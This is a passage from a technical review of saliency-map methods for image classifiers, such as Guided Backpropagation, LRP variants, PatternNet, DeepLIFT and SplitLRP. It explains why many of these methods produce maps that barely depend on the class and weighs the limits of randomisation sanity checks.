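The map is the sum of the weight vectors, each multiplied by its signal. The gradient uses all four signals and gives (0.92, −0.70) for "cat" and (−0.92, 0.70) for "teapot", which are exact opposites. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals and gives (2.23, −0.16) and (1.31, 0.54). These point at −4° and 22.5°, so both lie near the input. Their cosine similarity is 0.89.

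No fixed matrix can describe Guided Backpropagation's backward step, because it does not turn opposite signals into opposite maps as a linear rule would. The class also affects which neurons pass their signal on, whereas in the z+ chain it affects only the starting vector. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat this as a different failure, even though they measured CSC and found that random relevance vectors became nearly parallel under these rules too.

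The backward ReLU alone makes unrelated signals more similar. In a wide network with independent, normally distributed weights, two random signals start with a cosine similarity of about 0. The calculated similarity rises to 0.32 after one backward ReLU, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. With the plain gradient, it stays near 0. The rise is much slower than the collapse of a non-negative chain and falls short of the 0.99 measured in trained networks, so the ReLU can only be part of the explanation.

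### How the input image comes back

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, started by analysing a network of three layers: the input, a convolutional layer with *N* filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*. They proved (Theorem 1) that if *N* is large enough, the Guided Backpropagation map for any logit is approximately the input image.

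The proof looks at one patch of the image, *y*, the size of a filter. Each filter *w* contributes to the map at that patch if it was on, which means that w · y > 0, and if its weight *V* to the chosen logit is positive. With many filters, the sum is close to *N* times the average contribution. Since *V* and *w* are independent, that average splits into two factors:

average of [V]⁺ × average of *w* over the filters that are on, with the others counted as zero = c/√(2π) × c/√(2π) × y/‖y‖

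The second factor points along *y* because the active filters all lie on the same side as the patch, and their components perpendicular to *y* cancel. The class can affect the result only through the first factor, which is the same positive number for every logit. The result for each patch is therefore a copy of that patch, and the overlapping copies add up to the input image.

The copy isn't quite exact, because the formula divides each patch by its length ‖y‖. Nie and colleagues have to assume that all patches have the same length. In a real photograph they don't, so the recovered image has its bright and dark regions evened out. Nie and colleagues also thank Leon Sixt, first author of the 2020 study, for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem. The averaging step above holds under the stated assumptions.

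The same calculation explains why the gradient and Deconvnet behave differently from Guided Backpropagation in this network. The gradient keeps negative values of *V*, so the first factor averages to zero. Deconvnet ignores whether a filter was on, so it averages *w* over all directions and the second factor is zero. By Theorem 2, both maps are then approximately random noise.

### Local connections and max-pooling

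The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the filter. For 3 × 3 filters with three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected neuron is in effect a filter as large as the whole image, with 150,528 values instead of 27, so a fully connected layer would have to be thousands of times wider.

Their experiments support this. Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable tabby cat with a random convolutional network of 256 filters, but noise with a random fully connected network of 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller input image, the fully connected network gave a less recognisable result than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

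Deconvnet needs max-pooling to recover the image. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and in the backward pass it sends the signal only to the neuron that produced it. That neuron was almost always active, so max-pooling roughly replaces the forward mask that Deconvnet leaves out. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random network, the Deconvnet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. The replacement is imperfect because a window may contain no active neuron, or several, of which only one receives the signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in Deconvnet maps.

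### From random to trained networks

The argument for three layers also applies to deeper random networks, because the signals that reach the first convolutional layer are still approximately independent normal variables with mean zero. In a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

After training, the filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and drops out of the map. Higher layers remove more of the background. The map is then a partial copy of the image, and the patches that remain depend on the trained network but not on the class.

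The argument for that last claim is weaker than the theorem. Nie and colleagues compare histograms of the weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, and infer from their similarity that the two neurons would have almost the same map. This doesn't follow, because two unrelated lists of random numbers also have similar histograms. The histograms do support the idea that the weights resemble independent random draws, in which case averaging over many positive signals could again hide the class.

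The experiments on the trained network are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or Deconvnet. In another test, a very slight change to a picture of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

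They then mixed trained and random layers. The Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network when the weights were trained up to the start of the last convolutional block and random above it. Randomising only the first layer blurred the map, while randomising only a layer in the third block left it sharp but with much more background. The map therefore depends on the early layers and hardly on the fully connected ones, which is consistent with its failure in the top-down cascade.

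### Does RectGrad escape?

Kim and colleagues argued that the image-recovery theory does not apply to RectGrad, because its criterion, the product of activation and signal, is not normally distributed and its threshold varies from layer to layer. They also reported that RectGrad's maps are sensitive to class, based on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

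The two differences from the theory mean that the proof no longer applies, which leaves the question open. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so any signal that passes a threshold of zero or more must be positive. RectGrad therefore blocks everything that Guided Backpropagation blocks, and more. An adversarial image changes activations throughout the network as well as the predicted class. Because RectGrad ranks neurons by their activations, the change in activations alone can change its map. The random-logit test keeps the activations fixed, and RectGrad failed it at the 98th percentile.

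### The alignment theory of 2025

Zheng and colleagues classify Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule as "negative filtering rules". These backward rules follow the gradient but remove some terms, and the removal increases the dot product between the relevance arriving at a layer and that layer's activations. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between a map and the input image.

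Guided Backpropagation fits the definition. With the plain gradient, the dot product at one layer equals the sum of *h* × *r* over the neurons in the layer above. Guided Backpropagation removes the neurons with a negative *r*, which leaves only terms that are zero or positive, so the sum can't fall. The z+ rule removes negative weights instead, with the same effect when the relevance is positive. RectGrad is a less clear case, because the definition covers it at a threshold of zero, but a higher threshold also removes small positive terms and can lower the sum. If three neurons have products of 5, 1 and −0.5 and the threshold is 2, the sum falls from 5.5 to 5.

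The earlier result that the z+ map of a random network approximates the input comes from their Theorem 1. The theorem covers all such rules and doesn't need the normal distribution assumed in the 2018 proof. It requires only that the weight vectors point in every direction equally often and have a mean of zero.

Theorem 2 compares two signals arriving at a hidden layer, one exactly proportional to the layer's activations and one with independent random entries. The proportional signal produces a map at least as well aligned with the input as the random signal does, and the alignments are equal only if all the activations are equal. So a rule that aligns the signal with the activations in one layer should get better alignment in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels.

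This theorem assumes that the neurons' weight vectors all have the same length and are mutually orthogonal. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters of 27 numbers each, which can't all be orthogonal because at most 27 vectors of that size can be. Zheng and colleagues found that the conditions held approximately in a random VGG-16 and less well in the trained one. The theorem also covers only its two extreme signals, and real signals lie between them.

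One test of this idea replaced the gradient in VGG-16 with a modified rule one layer at a time, starting from the top and keeping the gradient in the layers below. Alignment with the input rose as more layers switched, whether the rule was Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad or z+. Alignment was highest in a variant that discarded the signal from above and sent down a layer's own activations instead, even though that variant contains no information about the class.

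In another experiment, random weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which favours no direction, gave about the same alignment as normally distributed ones, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave much worse alignment. Zheng and colleagues count this against the 2018 theory, which assumes a normal distribution. That seems too harsh, because Nie and colleagues proved that normal weights are sufficient for recovery but did not claim that they are necessary.

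The 2025 account is best read as an extension of the earlier one. It is also compatible with the rank-1 theorem where both apply, because the theorem shows that the z+ map stops depending on the class, and alignment describes the map that remains. Only the alignment argument applies to Guided Backpropagation.

### PatternNet estimates the signal

PatternNet and PatternAttribution don't put a ReLU on the backward signal. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, designed them to correct a fault that they found even in linear models. Suppose that two inputs are

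x = y × (1, 0) + ε × (1, 1)

where *y* is the quantity to predict and ε is noise that affects both inputs. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second input from the first cancels the noise. A gradient map therefore gives both inputs equal importance, although the second contains no trace of *y*. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet give the same answer, since they reduce to the gradient in a linear model.

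The remedy is to estimate the direction in which the input varies along with the output. This is the pattern vector,

a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

and in the example it is (1, 0), as it should be. For neurons followed by a ReLU, Kindermans and colleagues fit separate patterns for the inputs that turn the neuron on and those that leave it off. PatternNet then runs an ordinary backward pass with the "on" pattern in place of each neuron's weights. PatternAttribution uses the pattern multiplied entry by entry by the weights.

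The patterns did well on the measure Kindermans and colleagues devised for them, which is how much information about a neuron's output remains in its input after the estimated signal is removed. But this measure is calculated for each neuron separately, and the problem arises when the backward pass multiplies the layers' matrices together.

### One step of power iteration

Sixt and colleagues rewrite the pattern of a neuron with weights *w* as

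a = cov[h] w / (wᵀ cov[h] w)

where cov[h] is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. The denominator is a single number, so the direction of *a* is that of *w* after one multiplication by the covariance matrix. Repeating such a multiplication and rescaling each time is called power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvector. Here that is the direction in which the inputs vary most. Almost any starting vector ends up there, and a single step already covers part of the distance.

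Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 9 and 1, and two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weight vectors are at right angles, but the patterns, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the backward pass is nearly the same for both neurons.

In VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than 6 times the second largest in almost every layer. If the leading directions of successive layers line up, these ratios multiply, so five layers with a ratio of 6 would give a combined ratio of 7,776. PatternNet was among the fastest methods to converge. Sixt and colleagues note that this convergence may be desirable for PatternNet, whose purpose is to recover the signal in the input, but it still means the map can't explain a choice between classes.

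The likeness to power iteration is only approximate, because a neuron's "on" pattern uses only the inputs that activate it, so each neuron has its own covariance matrix. The original formula also differs slightly from the one Sixt and colleagues start from, in that it subtracts the neuron's average output over all inputs rather than over the activating ones. This difference adds a positive multiple of the average activating input to each pattern before scaling. Those averages are probably similar across neurons, so this would tend to strengthen the common direction.

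### PatternAttribution converges in measurements, without a proof

The argument for PatternNet does not apply to PatternAttribution, because multiplying by the weights can restore the differences between neurons. In the example above it does not restore them, since both neurons get (0.9, 0.1). More generally, if the inputs are uncorrelated, every entry of the product is a squared weight times a variance, divided by a positive number, so the matrix is non-negative, like one from the z+ rule.

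With correlated inputs, the outcome can be the reverse. Suppose both inputs have variance 5 and covariance 4, and the neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The patterns are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), again with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Multiplying them by the weights gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. In a chain of such layers, PatternNet would converge but PatternAttribution would not converge at all.

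Sixt and colleagues looked for a theorem that would settle which case a trained network resembles, but did not find one, so they computed the singular values of the VGG-16 matrices, treating each 3 × 3 filter as a set of 1 × 1 filters. The gap between the largest singular value and the rest was much larger for PatternAttribution than for the plain weights. They also checked whether the leading directions of neighbouring layers line up, since otherwise the gap needn't grow from layer to layer. Combining neighbouring layers reduced the gap for the plain weights but widened it in some layers for PatternAttribution.

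The CSC measurements support this conclusion, since PatternAttribution converged exponentially, though more slowly than PatternNet or LRP α1β0. But the explanation for this convergence is based on a single set of pattern matrices, a limitation that Sixt and colleagues acknowledge. Patterns are fitted to data, so a different network or training set would produce different ones, and no proof so far guarantees that those would also converge.

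## Why does DeepLIFT pass, and can failing methods be repaired?

DeepLIFT passes because its backward rule keeps separate scores for positive and negative relevance and lets each affect the other, so evidence can cancel as it is propagated back to the pixels. Most proposed repairs for failing methods restore negative signs near the output or subtract one map from another. These repairs make the maps more sensitive to the class, but most layers still multiply relevance by non-negative matrices.

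### DeepLIFT's reference input

DeepLIFT explains a difference between two inputs. The user picks a reference, such as an all-zero image or a blurred copy of the photograph, and runs both it and the actual image through the network. The relevance to be shared out is the difference between the two values of the chosen logit, f_k(x) − f_k(x⁰), where x⁰ is the reference. Instead of gradients, DeepLIFT passes back ratios of finite changes:

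(f(x) − f(x⁰)) / (x − x⁰)

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero gradient at x = 2. With a reference input of 0, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is 1/2, so DeepLIFT credits the input for the rise in the output.

DeepLIFT offers two rules for ReLUs, called Rescale and RevealCancel, but Sixt and colleagues trace its good behaviour to its rule for linear layers. Each layer has two relevance vectors, r⁺ for neurons whose activation is above its reference value and r⁻ for neurons below it. The rule for the first is

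r⁺ = mask × (W⁺ᵀ r⁺_above + W⁻ᵀ r⁻_above)

W⁺ contains the layer's positive weights, and W⁻ contains its negative weights with their minus signs. The mask sets r⁺ to zero for every neuron at or below its reference value. The rule for r⁻ is analogous.

Suppose a neuron above its reference value feeds two upper neurons through weights of 2 and −1. If the first upper neuron has an r⁺ of 3 and the second an r⁻ of 4, the lower neuron gets 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. If r⁻ is 8 for another class, the result becomes −2. Under the z+ rule, the connection with the negative weight would contribute nothing for either class.

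If the two vectors are equal, the sum in brackets becomes Wᵀr, which is the gradient's backward step through a linear layer. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, cite a proof that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equals gradient times input for ReLU networks with no biases and a reference of zero. At least in that case, DeepLIFT is no more prone to converge than the gradient is.

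### Removing the mixing

Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation with an ablation of DeepLIFT in which r⁺ uses only the positive weights and r⁻ only the negative ones, so neither vector can affect the other. The positive chain then contains only non-negative matrices. In the negative chain, the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries, so every pair of layers acts like one non-negative matrix. Both chains should therefore converge by the rank-1 theorem.

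Without the mixing, DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge. Numerical instability spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50, where the cosine similarity came out as 0. The ablation is still good evidence that DeepLIFT needs the mixing to avoid converging, because the rest of the method stayed the same. It doesn't show that mixing would prevent convergence in every method, since chains with negative entries can converge too.

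In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the saliency maps before and after. DeepLIFT's maps had a signed rank correlation of 0.274, a HOG score of 0.365 and an SSIM of 0.716, while gradient times input scored 0.082, 0.313 and 0.621. DeepLIFT therefore reacts to the last layers, though less than gradient times input does. Some of the remaining similarity probably comes from the photograph, since Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's input multiplier preserves image structure.

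### Why LRP-z does not converge

LRP-z splits relevance in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative. If z_j is the total input to neuron *j*, neuron *i* in the layer below receives

R_i = Σ_j (h_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

To see what this does over many layers, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_j = h_j s_j. If neuron *j* is on, its activation equals its total input, so h_j and z_j cancel. If it is off, its relevance is zero. This leaves

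R_i = h_i Σ_j w_ij s_j

where the sum covers only the neurons that are on. The factor for neuron *i* is therefore the sum of w_ij s_j, which is exactly how backpropagation computes the gradient. The factor starts at 1 for the chosen logit, so at the pixels the relevance is the gradient times the input. Max-pooling doesn't change this, because both methods send everything back to the neuron with the largest activation in the window.

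The chain of matrices in LRP-z thus contains the network's signed weights and behaves like the gradient's chain. This is why its cosine similarity stayed below the level that Sixt and colleagues measured for the converging methods. The drawback is a noisy map. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), which calls the rule LRP-0, notes that researchers generally use it only in the upper layers for this reason.

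### The alpha-beta scale

LRP αβ lets the user choose how much negative relevance to pass on. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtracts the second from the first. Setting α − β = 1 preserves the total relevance. The table shows how the rule divides a relevance of 10 at a neuron whose two inputs contribute 3 and −1.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Convergence measured by Sixt and colleagues |
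|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 (the z+ rule) | 10 | 0 | Among the fastest |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 20 | −10 | Still converges |
| α = 5, β = 4 | 50 | −40 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-z | 15 | −5 | Does not converge |

LRP-z has no fixed α and β. It splits relevance like an αβ rule in which α is the sum of the positive contributions divided by the neuron's total input, here 3/2, and β is the size of the negative sum divided by that total, here 1/2. Both grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling, so LRP-z need not converge as the α = 2 rule does, even though it passes on less negative relevance in this example.

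In a wide layer, the contributions usually nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 equally active inputs and random, normally distributed weights. If the neuron is on, α is typically about 16 and β about 15. LRP-z would then lie well beyond α = 5, which fits the order of the measurements. Trained weights aren't random, so these values are only a rough guide.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Under the rank-1 theorem, the second setting is a poor choice for a deep network, because it removes all negative relevance from a chain that already has more layers in which to converge. Raising α instead has a drawback too, since the maps for α = 5 were noisier. A user of a single LRP rule therefore has to trade clean maps against sensitivity to the later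 layers.

### Composite LRP

Composite LRP is meant to avoid this trade-off by applying LRP-z to the fully connected layers near the output and LRP αβ to the convolutional layers below. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed this combination as best practice for explaining deep convolutional networks. One extension also uses a flat rule in the lowest layers.

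The rule can change at different layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried using LRP-ε, the basic rule with a small stabilising constant, either in the last three layers or in all the fully connected layers. Both versions used α = 1, β = 0 everywhere else.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported better class sensitivity, and Sixt and colleagues confirmed part of the gain by testing composites with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, the maps now changed when the network's weights were randomised, but mostly in local brightness. The fine structure of the image stayed the same.

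CSC shows where this comes from. The two random relevance vectors stayed different through VGG-16's fully connected layers and began to align as soon as LRP αβ was applied in the convolutional layers. The fully connected layers take a 7 × 7 grid of locations as input, so they can make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but the convolutional layers determine the pattern within each region. The class information in such a map is therefore about as coarse as in a Grad-CAM map, although the map looks much sharper.

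The repair did less for ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. Below it, an average-pooling layer gives every location on the 7 × 7 grid the same gradient vector, whichever class is being explained. The 3 × 3 filters underneath then spread relevance across the small grid. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not remove global convergence in this network.

### Composites with the gamma rule

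Some later composites replace LRP αβ with LRP-γ. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and LRP-z^B near the input. LRP-γ works like LRP-z but multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ. With γ = 0.25, the neuron in the table would pass on about 13.6 and −3.6, values between those given by LRP-z and the z+ rule.

With γ = 0.25, a typical neuron in the wide random layer from above would split relevance like an αβ rule with α of about 4 and β of about 3, which gives an idea of how strongly this favours positive relevance. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence at α = 2 and α = 5, on either side of this point, so we would expect some convergence here too. This is a calculation for random weights, not a test result. Zimmermann and Loho used LRP with γ = 0.25 as a baseline when measuring how well maps locate objects, but left it out of their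 randomisation results.

### Contrastive LRP

Contrastive methods keep the backward rule unchanged in most of the network and compare two maps. Gu, Yang and Tresp began *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) with an experiment much like the random-logit test. For AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they made LRP maps for an image's top three classes and a fourth map for ten randomly chosen classes together. The maps for each image were almost identical.

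Their remedy is to make one map R for the class and another, R_dual, for its opposite. The result is

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

In the first version, the opposite is all the other classes, which start with equal shares of the original class's logit as their relevance. In the second, it is an artificial class whose last-layer weights are the original class's weights with their signs reversed. LRP preserves total relevance, so the maps for the original class and its opposite have the same sum. One can therefore be subtracted from the other without rescaling, which cancels what they have in common.

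On VGG-16, the plain LRP maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals, whereas the contrastive maps highlighted only the correct one. Gu and colleagues also ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The first was a pointing game, in which they kept only the strongest part of each map and counted how often it fell inside the box around the object. Contrastive LRP beat plain LRP throughout. In the second, they covered a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel and measured how far the class's score fell.

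| Method | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The improvement over plain LRP is clear on AlexNet but only about 4% to 5% on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation had the largest drop on VGG-16, although its map is almost the same for every class. Covering the main object probably lowers the score whether or not the map depends on the class, so this test is weak evidence of class sensitivity. The zebra and elephant maps are better evidence, but they are only individual examples. Gu and colleagues add that the contrastive maps weren't always meaningful and that similar classes still got similar maps.

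Sixt and colleagues object that the subtraction leaves the convergence in place. The two-neuron chain from the rank-1 argument shows how both sides can be right. After four layers, the relevance vectors for its two classes were (0.433, 0.567) and (0.425, 0.575). Subtracting the second from the first and removing negative values leaves (0.008, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled for display. The same steps with the classes swapped give (0, 1). The maps now look completely different, although less than 1% of the relevance differs between the classes.

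That small difference can still be informative, as the zebra and elephant example suggests. With enough layers, however, the differences should converge too. Subtraction removes the dominant pattern, but the next strongest pattern then takes its place, so different classes again get much the same map apart from its sign and size.

Gu and colleagues blame the original failure on ReLU masks and pooling switches (the record of which neuron had the largest value in each pooling window). Sixt and colleagues misdescribe this view as blaming missing masks. The masks and switches restrict relevance to the same paths for every class. But the gradient uses them too, and its maps differ far more between classes, so the masks and switches alone can't explain the failure.

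### Contrastive Excitation BP

Zhang and colleagues brought the negative signs into the backward pass itself. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, contrastive Excitation BP changes only the last fully connected layer, where the relevance for class *k* becomes

(Z⁺ − N⁺) m_k

Here m_k is a vector with a 1 for class *k* and zeros elsewhere, Z⁺ is the matrix of positive shares, and N⁺ is the same matrix computed from the negated weights. Inputs that support the class start with positive relevance, and inputs that oppose it start with negative relevance. All layers below use the ordinary z+ rule.

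That rule is linear, so subtracting before or after the lower layers gives the same result. If both methods use the same rules below the last layer, contrastive Excitation BP therefore gives the same map as the reversed-weights version of contrastive LRP, up to a constant factor and the final removal of negative values. Gu and colleagues present their method as similar to Zhang and colleagues'. They object only to normalising maps by their maximum before subtracting them, because a single noisy pixel could determine that maximum.

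Sixt and colleagues accept that class sensitivity improves, but they warn that with more fully connected layers, the maps would again become insensitive to the class across the whole image. The differences between classes would keep shrinking, although rescaling the map for display could hide this for a while.

### Making the classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora designed their method to pass the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. They start from gradient times input, whose scores add up to the logit in a ReLU network without biases. This is because multiplying the input by a positive λ multiplies the output by λ, and differentiating f(λx) = λf(x) at λ = 1 gives x · ∇f(x) = f(x). For VGG-19, which has biases, they found a roughly linear relation between the sum of the scores and the logit. This lets them compare a pixel's scores across the maps for different classes.

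The method computes a map for every class and lets the classes compete for each pixel. A positive score stays in the chosen class's map only if no other class gives the pixel a higher score, and a negative score stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other scores become zero. For example, a pixel that scores 0.5 for "cat" stays in the "cat" map if it scores 0.3 for "dog", but is removed if it scores 0.7 for "dog".

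With random weights, every class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora put the chance of keeping a pixel at 1/k for *k* classes, but about 2/k seems closer, since the lowest scores are kept as well as the highest. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this would leave about 300 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, so the map would be almost blank.

They argue that more of the map should survive competition between classes in a trained network. The winning logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so its gradient is more strongly correlated with the input. Each class's score also tends to come from a small part of the image. If two classes each use 20% of the pixels, chosen independently, they compete for only 4% of the image.

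They tested the method on VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs. When they randomised any single layer, including the last, the map of a bird went almost blank, while gradient times input kept showing the bird. They also applied competition to LRP on VGG-16, which removed much but not all of the bird's outline. They call this version CLRP, the same abbreviation that Gu and colleagues use for contrastive LRP. They present example maps as evidence, without similarity scores.

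Competition makes the map depend on the weights but adds no new information about any pixel. If a method has fully converged, each class's map is the same pattern multiplied by that class's logit. When the pattern and the logits are positive, the class with the highest logit keeps the whole map and every other class gets a blank one. The method would then do well on the random-logit test for correctly classified images, but it still couldn't show which pixels support one class over another.

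### SplitLRP

A method published in January 2026 shows that the old problem can return in a new form. Zimmermann and Loho rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks that contain no negative weights. Each layer has two sets of activations, a⁺ and a⁻, whose difference is the original activation. Before the activation function, they are combined as follows:

z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + |W⁻|a⁻

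z⁻ = |W⁻|a⁺ + W⁺a⁻

The new activations are max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻, and their difference is ReLU(z⁺ − z⁻), as in the original network. SplitLRP then sends relevance back through the combined network with LRP-ε, starting from the chosen class's positive output.

Zimmermann and Loho applied the parameter-randomisation test to four versions of SplitLRP, again with the last three layers of VGG-16 randomised.

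| Method | Signed rank correlation | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.446 to 0.562 |
| Deconvnet | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |

The rank correlation shows that randomisation left SplitLRP's pixels in almost exactly the same order, so SplitLRP fails this test, as Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge. SSIM alone would suggest that SplitLRP depends more on the last layers than DeepLIFT does, but a change in scale could explain the low SSIM. If randomisation multiplied every score by 0.41, SSIM would fall to about 0.5 wherever the small constants in its formula are negligible.

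One proposed explanation for the failure is that gradients explode because the split network has no negative weights. A simpler explanation follows from the rank-1 theorem. If all weights and activations are non-negative, LRP-ε has no negative contributions to pass on, so it is practically the same as the z+ rule. LRP also keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so growing gradients alone wouldn't erase the influence of the last layers.

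SplitLRP and DeepLIFT both keep two streams of relevance that feed into each other. In DeepLIFT, the connections between the streams have negative weights, so one stream can cancel part of the other. In SplitLRP, they have positive weights, so the streams can only add up.

Two related methods from the same paper, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, subtract an offset from the gradients at each layer of the backward pass. Zimmermann and Loho describe both methods as less similar to their original maps than all the baselines. This holds for SSIM, where the two methods scored from 0.09 to 0.32, but not for rank correlation, where they scored from 0.10 to 0.73 and gradient times input scored 0.08. They leave a version of SplitLRP for transformers to future work.

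## Can an uninformative map pass, or a faithful one fail?

Pure noise can pass either test with nearly the best possible score, and a faithful map can fail because it keeps much of its pattern after part of the network is randomised. The result also depends on what the network learned to classify and on how researchers measure similarity. These problems are a stronger reason to doubt rankings of methods than to discount a failure in which the map hardly changes at all.

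### Noise lowers SSIM

Both tests count a low SSIM as a good result, and Binder and colleagues prove that noise gets one. Take two maps of the same image, and fix the mean and variance of the scores in each patch. As long as the covariance between the patches isn't negative, their Theorem 1 puts the lowest expected absolute SSIM at a covariance of zero, where it is at most

C2 / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

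For the two patches in the earlier example, each with a variance of 0.04, this is about 0.01.

Covariance appears only in the numerator of SSIM's second factor, 2σ_AB + C2, so the score falls as the covariance falls. A map of independent random numbers has an expected covariance of zero with any other map. Covariance can also be negative, but a method doesn't need that to do well, because noise already scores almost 0.

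Real saliency maps are only partly noise. Suppose a method copies a fixed outline from the photograph and adds noise that changes whenever the weights change. Its maps reveal nothing about the network. If outline and noise each supply half of the variance of 0.04, the covariance between the maps before and after randomisation is 0.02, and the second factor of SSIM is about 0.51. If noise supplies three quarters of the variance, the factor falls to about 0.26. The methods that Sixt and colleagues counted as passing the random-logit test scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so this uninformative method would look at least as good.

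Gradient maps are noisy. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so much that its statistics resemble those of a random process. Binder and colleagues say that gradient times input inherits this noise, as do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. They conclude that a similarity score shouldn't be used to rank methods, because it can't separate the effect of randomising the network from the amount of noise in the map.

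Gradient noise is determined by the weights, so a change in it does show that the map depends on them, but this dependence can be uninformative. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the weights and the class number, then displays the output. New weights or a new class would give an unrelated map, so the program would pass both tests almost perfectly, yet nobody could learn anything from its maps. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the parameter and label randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

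Other measures have the same weakness. In their supplement, Binder and colleagues prove that Spearman rank correlation is likewise lowest, at zero, when the ranks are unrelated (again leaving negative covariance aside). They also consider the mean squared difference between two maps, after dividing each by the square root of its second moment. A larger difference counts as a better result on this measure, and the expected difference is 2 if the maps are unrelated and at least one has a mean of zero.

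Binder and colleagues ran the cascade on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and some gradient-based methods scored close to 2. They take this as a possible sign of noise. The score is weak evidence of noise, because a clean map that changed into an unrelated clean map could also score 2.

*Playing the Network Backward* omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation and HOG instead. Rank correlation avoids SSIM's problems with scaling and constants, but noise still lowers it. Zimmermann and Loho respond to the same critique by treating randomisation as a complementary diagnostic, which is safer than relying on a different similarity score.

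Five of the critique's six authors, all but Weber, also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP (Sebastian Lapuschkin under his earlier surname, Bach), and the two tests count against several versions of LRP. This is a reason to look more closely at the critique's experiments, whose example maps come from LRP, but it doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check in a few lines.

### Noise in the random-logit test

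Binder and colleagues discuss only parameter randomisation, but their theorem should also apply to the random-logit test. This is an inference from the algebra. The proof covers any two maps of the same image, whether they differ because of new weights or a new class. A method that drew fresh noise for every logit would therefore get an SSIM near 0.

It is less certain how much noise helps real gradient maps pass the random-logit check. The gradients for two logits go through the same ReLUs and lower weights, so they may share some of their noise, and shared noise raises SSIM instead of lowering it. Comparing the maps for many pairs of logits before and after averaging out the noise would help settle this.

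In both tests, noise that the two maps don't share can make their similarity score too low, but it can't explain a score near 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why LRP α1β0 gives almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". The convergence measure of Sixt and colleagues also compares relevance vectors inside the network, so it doesn't depend on SSIM.

### What the lower layers ignore

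The other half of the critique concerns how much a faithful map ought to change. In a top-down cascade, the lower layers stay trained while the upper ones become random. Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x, θ_R) = g(φ(x), θ_R)

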